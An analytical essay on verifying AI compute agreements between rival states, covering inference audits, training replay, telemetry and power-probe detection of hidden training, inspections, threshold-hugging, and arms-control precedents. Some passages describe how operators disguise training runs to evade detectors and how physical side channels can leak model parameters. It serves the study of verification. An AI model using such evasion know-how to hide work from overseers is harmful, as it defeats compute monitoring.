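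*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing commercial AI services, gives an example of a much weaker test. The provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches only 1% of the dishonest answers, yet auditing about 3,000 requests exposes the cheating with 95% probability. The example assumes that the test never flags an honest answer. The false-alarm rate would have to be very close to zero, because flagging one honest answer in 1,000 would produce about as many false alarms as correct ones.

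### When honest work does not match

Recomputing a declared job is an inexact test, because the results often differ even when the declaration was honest. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training, explains that two runs with different random starting points end with different but equally valid parameters. Inspectors can therefore compare only short stretches that begin from a recorded state. Even those can differ slightly, because computers round off numbers and different chips add them in different orders.

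A trained model can give different answers to the same input, which makes its output hard to verify. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with settings meant to remove all randomness, and gave 80 different answers. The paper's method fixes the random numbers the model uses to choose each token, and the checker's copy of the model then agrees with the provider's on more than 98% of tokens. From 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly separate the original model from one that the provider had secretly compressed to save money. It was less reliable at detecting small changes when honest providers used different chips, because the checker then has to accept a wider range of results as honest. This prevents false alarms but lets more small deviations pass.

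A developer can also make training exactly repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every calculation while training a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that an auditor can replay any step on an ordinary graphics card and get the same result to the last digit. Rounding would then cause no false alarms, though a hardware fault still could. This slowed training to about a fifth of normal speed. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests a less demanding scheme, in which the trainer seals its records and the auditor replays selected parts. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the scheme rejected false reports, skipped steps and swapped data, but the paper cautions that these tests do not prove the protocol secure. The largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger than the models used in either paper.

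For an international agreement, the checks could take place in what Harack and colleagues call a mutually verified data centre, which both sides would inspect and guard. B would bring in its model and the selected records, the computers there would repeat the work, and A would learn only whether the results matched. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm amodo, describes a pilot that applies Karvonen and colleagues' method to a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. The article gives no error rates for either project.

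A would also have to check that the declared work accounts for all of a cluster's capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that capacity from measurements such as power use. But honest operators differ in how efficiently they use their chips. If A expects 40% of peak speed and B reaches only 30%, a quarter of the expected computing will seem to be missing even though B has declared everything.

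### Telling training from inference

If the rule only bans training models on a cluster, A might not need B's records. Large training runs have a distinctive pattern of activity and need very fast connections between chips. Inspectors could limit those connections or measure their use, as MIRI suggests, or they could measure how much power the chips draw.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

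About 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct, in a collection where 62% of the runs were training. If only 1% of the clusters under an agreement were secretly training, about 25% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The results also assume that the operator cannot alter the readings, which today's chips do not guarantee.

A meter that belongs to the inspector avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Their inference recordings covered only the stage when a model reads a prompt, not when it writes an answer, so the false-alarm rate for an ordinary chatbot service could differ. They also tested only one chip, whereas a real site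 might have 100,000 behind one meter.

Detection across a whole site has only been simulated. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide training. The best disguise they found escaped detection on 13% of simulated days, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% a day, but it nearly doubled the compute that training needed. Ordinary equipment can also produce signals that look like training. In their measurements of an A100, the chip's own power control produced a regular cycle whenever the workload varied. They suggest keeping a list of such harmless signals for each site. This would reduce false alarms, but a cheater could try to hide training behind any signal on the list.

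### Trusting the chip or the cables

AI chips could in principle record their own use for verification. A secure chip starts only with approved software, logs what it does and signs the log with a secret key. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But A has to trust that nobody altered the chip in the factory or extracted its key, and older chips may need replacing. A failed software update could also leave an unaltered chip unable to sign its log, which would look the same as tampering.

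Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. In their design, devices on every cable into and out of a data centre compute a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short code that anyone with the data can recompute but that does not reveal the data itself. A receives only the hashes, and optical splitters let B see everything A receives. Later, A picks some hashes, and B must produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility.

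This would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building through the cables, but it would not prevent the work itself. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. B would have to store all its traffic for as long as the agreement required. If a disk failure destroyed some of the data, a later sample could include a gap that B could not explain.

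### People inside the laboratory

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could read the logs of a training run and ask the engineer who started it what it was for. AI Frontiers proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would get similar access to the other country's leading laboratories. They would work on site and could read, but not change, each laboratory's messages, code and records of chip use. AI Frontiers argues that this needs no new technology, because most AI companies already log experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes.

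Human inspectors could check compliance with rules that meters cannot, such as a ban on letting AI systems design their successors, but they would have to interpret what they saw. AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. A forbidden experiment is harder to identify than a warhead because researchers often run the same test to make a model safer and to make it more capable.

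AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors use AI agents to search the records. If an agent read a million messages and log entries a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 100 false leads every day. Inspectors on site could dismiss many of them by talking to the people involved. They could therefore resolve a false alarm more easily than an analyst who has only a satellite image, provided that they check each flag before treating it as a finding.

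Employees may also report a breach. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its verification mechanisms, and Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if only 20 do. Employees may also report innocent projects, since someone who sees only part of a secret but lawful project could easily misunderstand it. If 10,000 employees each have a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistaken report in a year, the chance of at least one is 63%.

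### How much an inspection gives away

A state may refuse these methods even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack or overtake that state. They find evidence of this in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

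Gan's model of a pause, with some invented additions, shows when the trade-off between detection and secrecy rules out an agreement. In the model, each country gains 1.5 points from cooperating, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%. Suppose full access would expose 90% of secret advances, and partial access reduces both detection and the loss of secrets in proportion. If country B would lose 2 points from exposed secrets under full access, it would lose about 0.7 at a 32% chance of discovery, and the agreement would still be worthwhile. If it would lose 5 points under full access, it would lose about 1.8 at the same chance of discovery, which is more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

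Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Agreements are least likely when both are true, as seems to be the case for AI chips. Inspectors can recognise a battleship by sight, but to learn what a GPU is doing they may have to examine the data of a bank or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that an agreement might have to cover such sensitive work. They still expect rules on data centres to become verifiable, but expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons.

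The technical replies try to show A more about compliance without revealing more about anything else. Hashes, a jointly guarded facility and zero-knowledge proofs are all meant to do this. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer first commits to a model, and an auditor then chooses the test questions. The developer proves how that model performs without showing its parameters or training data. This could support a limit on capability but not one on training compute, because the proof covers the finished model, not its training. Such proofs have also been slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier system would need about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer, after 23 days of preparation.

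An agreement could also specify a probe that takes fewer measurements per second, which should give away less about the model while detecting training nearly as well. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and parameters, and even users' text, so a probe that detects training could also help A steal the model. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

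AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection would sacrifice little secrecy because states can already steal most of what AI companies know. If that is true, the companies have less to lose from inspectors than they fear. The argument is weaker for military laboratories, which guard their work more closely, and it would weaken further as companies improved their security. Inspectors would also give a rival continuous, legal access to discoveries that its spies might obtain only late or in part.

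## Conduct just under the limit and gradual encroachment

Even with perfect verification, A would learn only whether B has exceeded a limit. B might engage in threshold-hugging, which means staying just inside a limit, for example by sizing every training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the limit is 10²⁶. B might also use salami tactics, a series of steps that are each too small to justify a response. Either way, A sees its rival gain but cannot point to a clear violation.

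### Why rivals want precise lines

An exact limit lets a rival stay just under it, but rivals find it hard to agree on a vague one. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains why with a thought experiment about limited war. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, and they win a prize only if they all write the same one. Schelling predicts that simple all-or-nothing limits, such as no use at all, will produce matches, while anyone who picks a maximum bomb size or distance will match few others. One point on a continuous scale is much like the next, so neither side can be confident that the other has chosen the same one.

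Thomas Schelling's real example is poison gas in the Second World War. In passages from *Arms and Influence* that appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he says that "no gas" is simple and unambiguous, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

Negotiators of an AI treaty can write down a numerical limit instead of having to guess it, as enemies in a war must. But a model does not change abruptly at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not be the dramatic act that Schelling thought crossing a stable limit must be. A round number helps a little, since he allowed that even a parallel of latitude could serve when no more natural line was available. A ban on all training at a particular site would be closer to his ideal, and B could not train just under the limit because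 the limit would be zero.

### Steps too small to answer

Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* illustrates salami tactics with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight. Every commitment has some level below which nobody will enforce it, and that level is usually unclear. A challenger can therefore test it with a small step, call the step an accident if it meets resistance, and treat it as a precedent if it doesn't.

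Suppose A and B freeze their computing capacity at 100 units each, and A ignores any rise of up to 10% since the last review as possible measurement error. B adds 9% before each of eight reviews. It passes all of them and ends with

100 × 1.09⁸ = 199 units,

almost double what it promised. If A had compared each reading with the original 100, B would have failed the second review, at 118.8 units. The comparison also copes better with noise. An instrument that is typically off by 10% can't distinguish a 9% rise from no change, but it would seldom miss a doubling.

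Under the response rule p > F / (F + M), A might let every step pass. If a mistaken response does nine times as much harm as ignoring one step, A should respond only when it is 90% sure that the step was a deliberate violation. The eight steps together do eight times the harm of one, so the required confidence falls to 53% when A judges them as a whole. A government that judges each step separately could make eight reasonable decisions and still lose what the agreement was protecting.

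Each step in gradual encroachment is a small fait accompli, a gain that one side takes without asking and leaves the other to accept or reverse. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, finds that states are more drawn to this method when retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, the steps are easy, and the encroaching state can calm fears of further advances. At least the first two conditions hold for AI, since retaliation could restart the race and a state cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

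The best data come from territorial seizures. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected all the land grabs since 1918 in which a state simply took what it wanted. Two thirds targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. His 2026 book, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have persisted. The figures cover only land that states seized, so they don't measure how many grey areas states left alone. The comparison with AI is also limited because a border is much easier to watch than a data centre.

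Clearer wording only partly solves the problem. In slides for NSI (2018), Altman calls a clear declaration "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin, whom an invader would have had to fight. A tripwire turns a gradual advance into a single visible act. An AI tripwire might be an inspector's seal on the cables that B would need to join two clusters. B could not gradually expand the cluster without breaking the seal, but a careless technician could also break it and cause a false alarm.

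### Ten thousand tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a cap can become a target. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers, but for other warships, including cruisers, it set only a maximum size of 10,000 tons and gun calibre of 8 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, Britain wanted 70 cruisers, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the negotiators gave up on limiting their number. They took the size limit from an existing British class, and navies soon adopted it as the standard for new "treaty cruisers".

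Some ships exceeded the 10,000-ton cap. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, which entered service in 1931, displaced 11,683 tons by the treaty's measure, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. This was 17% over the cap. Weighing a ship at sea would not have shown whether it complied, because the treaty's measure left out fuel. *Gorizia* displaced 14,301 tons with a full load, and even a lawful cruiser could weigh well over 10,000 tons when loaded.

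Britain learned by luck that *Gorizia* was overweight. The blog Last Stand on Zombie Island recounts that an explosion on board in August 1936 forced her into the British port of Gibraltar for repairs, where dockyard workers could easily see the excess weight. British officials examined her and concluded that she exceeded the limit, but made no formal complaint, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). A precise limit and good evidence were not enough to produce a response, perhaps because the treaty was due to expire four months later and a dispute seemed pointless.

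The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had by then added the missing limits on total tonnage for three of the navies. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the allowances for heavy cruisers as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. The American total allowed exactly eighteen ships at the full 10,000 tons. With total tonnage capped, a navy that built its cruisers close to the size limit could now have fewer of them.

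### Nvidia's chips for China

US export controls on AI chips produced the same behaviour within weeks. The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing speed with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600. Nvidia cut this rate to 400, left the processing speed alone and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 by slowing the H100's connection to other chips. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's clear test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

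A year later, the government dropped the connection speed from its test, which brought both chips under the export controls. By then, Chinese companies had bought H800s, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on them. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes how, after the change, American chipmakers had to seek licences or reduce performance before shipping. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but more memory, so it was much better suited to running models than to training them.

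American officials did not describe this conduct consistently. Built In reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" like the H20. But in December 2023 she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and the new chip let China do advanced AI work, she would restrict it the next day. Nvidia had treated the limit as permission to sell anything below it, while Raimondo cared about what the chips could do.

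The limits then tightened and later loosened. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, Newsday reported. A January 2026 rule made it possible to license sales of the far stronger H200, with officials judging each application case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

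The new rule also capped the volume of sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* cites an estimate that the cap would allow about 900,000 chips. By 11 May, officials had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Huamani and Rugaber (2026) in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. That is 98% of the estimate, but it would be wrong to call this hugging the limit, because the two figures may not cover the same chips and few had been delivered. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries under Chinese import licences began only in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import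 licenses*, and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals.

The dispute has since turned to who uses the chips and where. On 31 May the Bureau confirmed that the most advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disputed whether the rules had ever allowed such sales. Depending on how one read the earlier text, the purchases were either lawful use of a gap or violations that nobody had stopped.

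Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve customers in China to identify their users. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Bureau said it would stop companies from using remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions, and a Republican congressman had earlier called such access "a real tool to sidestep" them. Huamani and Rugaber report that Nvidia called its own H200 shipments "legal and authorized". US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on suspicion of diverting restricted chips to China. Diversion would be a clear violation, but from outside it could look much like the rental business, since Chinese firms use Nvidia chips in both cases.

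The US government could rewrite these limits whenever it disliked the result, because it was regulating its own companies. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on each revision, and a party that had designed its programme around the old limit would have a reason to refuse.

### What hugging says about a rival

There seems to be no public evidence that developers size training runs to stay under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶, but McCandlish noted that many were far below it. Developers also have little reason to stay just under either threshold, because crossing it mainly brings reporting duties and safety requirements. Economists detect people keeping their incomes just under tax thresholds by looking for an unusual cluster of incomes there. The same test on training runs would need compute figures accurate to a few percent, but even Epoch AI's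 best estimates can be off by a factor of three.

A treaty limit would give developers a stronger motive to stay just under it. Doing so would cause more false alarms, since a small measurement error is enough to make a party near the limit appear to have exceeded it. Small accidents would also cause real breaches, much as Iran slightly exceeded its heavy-water limit under the 2015 nuclear deal.

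Compute use just under the limit gives A only weak evidence of B's bad faith, because a developer that intends to comply still has reason to use all the compute the agreement allows. Suppose 60% of honest parties stay just under the limit, and 90% of cheats do so before they break it. Seeing B do this multiplies the odds that B is a cheat by 90/60, or 1.5. If A had put the probability of cheating at 5%, it would rise to only about 7%.

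### Four ways to blunt the edge

The parties could agree to keep a safety margin below the limit. How large it must be depends on how accurately they can measure each other's compute. If A's estimates are typically off by a factor of two, B would have to stay below about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to keep the risk of appearing to exceed 10²⁶ under 5%. With a typical error of 6%, B could go up to 9 × 10²⁵. It is unclear what should happen when B enters the margin. If A treats that as a breach, the margin just becomes a lower limit that B can stay barely under, and if nothing happens, B has no reason to stay out. Requiring B to explain the run would be a workable middle course.

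Broad standards deal more directly with conduct just under the limit. An exact rule, such as a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, defines the forbidden conduct in advance. A standard states a purpose, such as not training models that greatly increase the risk of a biological attack, and leaves someone to judge afterwards whether a party has respected it. Raimondo's warning worked like a standard, and a standard could have covered the A800 from the start. But Nvidia had to accept her judgement, whereas rival states have no authority above them. Each would interpret the standard for itself, with the same problems as "comparable" safeguards in OpenAI's policy. Honest disagreement would lead to accusations even if measurements were perfect.

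Schelling saw some value in such uncertainty, because loopholes are less inviting if the other side has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not. This is dangerous in a reciprocal commitment, since B would see an unpredictable reaction to lawful conduct as a false alarm. It would be safer to use the exact rule to define a breach and the standard only to justify a request for talks.

Cumulative limits are the natural answer to salami tactics. Without one, B could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, continue training it seven times with the same amount, and call these eight lawful runs, though they total 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting all the operations that go into a model over its lifetime would expose this, but the parties would have to agree on what to count. If B merged two models or distilled one from another, for example, each case would need a ruling. Errors in the records would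 also add up over the years. B could also stay just under a cumulative limit, or use it up in one large run.

A limit can be based on breakout time, which is how long a party would need to go from compliance to the forbidden capability. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other states would have time to respond. For AI, suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and that H100 chips run at 40% of their peak speed. The table shows how long 100,000 chips would take to train the model, and how many chips B could keep if the parties wanted a year's warning.

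| When | FLOP needed | Breakout time with 100,000 H100s | Chips allowed for one year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁷ | 293 days | 80,000 |
| After a year of threefold efficiency growth | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 98 days | 27,000 |
| After a year of sixfold efficiency growth | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 49 days | 13,000 |

Staying right at such a limit does less harm, because a party there is still a year from the danger, but nobody can observe breakout time. Inspectors can count chips, but the FLOP needed for a dangerous model is a forecast, and the last two rows differ by a factor of two because of one disputed growth rate. Enriching uranium takes a predictable amount of work, but AI models increasingly help to build their successors, so a party may cover the last part of the distance faster than the first. Aiming for a breakout time of two or three years would leave room for error, but would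 mean giving up many more chips.

Drawing the line earlier also gives more warning but can make violations less clear. Altman and Miller study how states seeking nuclear weapons exploit the weaknesses of different red lines, such as those against enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but by then the state already has a weapon. Enrichment happens earlier but also has civilian uses, so it is a less clear sign. A breakout limit on AI would be an early line too, and would mostly restrict ordinary computing. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved, and B might see each reduction as A moving the line after B had complied with it.

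## Arms control disputes in which cheating was suspected

Governments have accused each other of breaking arms limits for decades, and later evidence sometimes shows whether they were right. For AI commitments, it matters both whether the accusation was correct and whether the countries kept to the limits afterward. A correct accusation can do more damage than a false one. For years the United States wrongly accused the Soviet Union of nuclear tests above the agreed size limit, but both countries kept to it. In 2002, a largely correct US accusation against North Korea led to the collapse of the agreement between them.

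### How rock made Soviet tests look too large

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two sides also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause.

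Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant test by measuring the height of the waves it sends through the Earth, converting that height into a magnitude, and comparing it with magnitudes from explosions of known yield. For this comparison, the United States used tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves that arrive first. The rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same yield produces larger P waves at distant stations. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when the formula based on Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion under an Alaskan island.

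Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions as

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

To use it for a Soviet test, an analyst first has to subtract a correction for the rock. After 1976 the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose to about 6.2. The table shows how much the estimated yield of such a test depends on the correction.

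| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20, the official US value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

Two separate methods support the value of 0.45. Yields estimated from surface waves, which the deep rock hardly weakens, were only a quarter to a third of those estimated from P waves with the uncorrected formula. The travel times of P waves also pointed to a correction of 0.45. Even with this correction, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought a slightly larger correction or local differences in rock could explain the excess, and did not treat it as proof of cheating.

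### The calibration dispute

The US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit as soon as the treaty took effect in April 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that its estimates needed a correction for the rock, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating a Soviet test. This meant accepting more false alarms to miss fewer violations. From the early 1980s until 1990, the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

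According to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, those who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, while the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes estimated that the seven largest tests of 1976–82 were all close to the 150-kiloton limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that, within a year of a change that halved the American estimates, the Soviets nearly doubled the yields of their tests and again appeared to break the limit. But yields would also rise if the Soviets were working up to the limit. Sykes's *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991) shows many of the tests clustered around 138 kilotons, and American tests also clustered just below 150. When a country tests right at the limit, random error alone will put about half of the estimates above it. By the same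 methods, about as many American tests as Soviet ones seemed to break the limit.

The official margin of error was a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both measuring 150 or below was less than one in 1,600, so a country could not rely on measurement error to hide repeated violations. Combining three independent methods would also have cut the margin to a factor of about 1.5. The error in the rock correction, however, inflated every P-wave estimate, so each new Soviet test seemed to confirm the charge of cheating.

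Some officials treated uncertainty about Soviet compliance as evidence of cheating. In 1988 William Burns, who directed the US arms control agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. According to van der Vink and Paine, this was his reason for calling Soviet violations likely. The treaty required both sides to exchange the yields of calibration tests, but only after ratification. Senators who doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields held up ratification, which delayed the data that would have improved the measurements.

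### What the 1988 experiment changed

President Reagan wanted to replace remote seismology with a method called CORRTEX. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, also judged seismic yield estimates too inaccurate for effective verification. In CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. But a one-metre mistake in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

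In August 1988 Soviet scientists watched the Americans measure an American test in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk. The official results were secret, so the table gives the figures that reached the public, mostly through newspapers.

| Test | On-site measurement | Remote seismic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, August 1988 | 155 to 163 kilotons | 140 kilotons (Soviet) |
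| Semipalatinsk, September 1988 | 115 kilotons (US) and 122 kilotons (Soviet) | 113 kilotons |

Washington's preferred method of measuring yield put a test at the United States' own test site above the 150-kiloton limit. American officials said the yield was clearly below the limit, which was well within the method's margin of error, and the Soviet news agency TASS noted the irony. For the test at Semipalatinsk, the seismic estimate in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) was within about 8% of both on-site figures.

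The experiment let a US government team measure the yield of an explosion at the Soviet site. Hafemeister (2005), who worked on nuclear testing at the State Department in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the agencies split three to three that year over the charge that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. State, Energy and the CIA did not believe it, but the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office did, and Reagan sided with them. Hafemeister says that only the on-site measurements changed the political judgement, though geophysicists had already found the right correction. President Bush dropped the "likely violation" charge in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December with a new protocol for on-site measurement, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the success of the joint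 experiment.

Sykes later estimated that five Soviet tests had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. Those estimates are consistent with compliance, within the margin of error, but they cannot rule out breaches of 10% or less. The charge of large violations was a false alarm. The limit survived it partly because neither side had much to gain from exceeding 150 kilotons, since both had tested bigger designs before April 1976. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the rock correction is an analyst's allowance for the efficiency of a rival's training methods. An agreement could require a calibration run, in which both sides count the operations, at signing instead of after ratification.

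### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with poisons made by fungi. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans such attacks, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died, and an American laboratory had found fungal toxins in a few samples.

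The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen that bees had digested. In 1984 Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley watched wild honeybees in Thailand produce a similar shower of droppings. British and US Army laboratories failed to find the toxins in other samples. Defenders of the charge reply that bee droppings do not explain the reported deaths and that toxins could have decayed before testing. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified files and concluded that the evidence strongly suggested, but did not prove, that chemical or biological weapons had been used. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation. It is doubtful because laboratories could not reproduce the original results, but no test can now settle what happened in villages in Laos more than forty years ago.

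The United States kept to the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Reagan administration cited yellow rain when it argued for new chemical weapons, and the country resumed producing them in 1987 after an 18-year pause.

### A mistaken belief and a real violation

The Biological Weapons Convention has no provision for inspections. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the programme's civilian side, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged the Soviet belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme.

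It is unclear whether this belief caused the Soviet cheating or was only an excuse for it. If the belief was sincere, it was a false alarm that the United States had no chance to correct, because Moscow could not ask for an explanation without inviting questions about its own laboratories.

American suspicion had better grounds in the case of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city where an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 killed at least 66 people. Washington raised it as a possible violation in 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, the critic of the yellow rain charge, found the meat explanation plausible for years, but his team's fieldwork in the early 1990s showed that most victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on a single day. By that time a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected and described the wider Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris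 Yeltsin had acknowledged the military's responsibility for the outbreak. The United States had given up its own biological weapons because it saw little use for them. Soviet cheating did not change that judgement, so the United States did not restart its programme.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because an inland radar could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites and accused the United States of violating the treaty with radars in Greenland and Britain.

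The American charge was correct. Members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and his government agreed to dismantle the radar. Hafemeister calls the radar a clear breach that would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build its own missile defences. Because the radar was so large and stood in a forbidden place, the two sides could dispute little except its purpose. An AI data centre may be just as easy to see, but its location would seldom violate an agreement.

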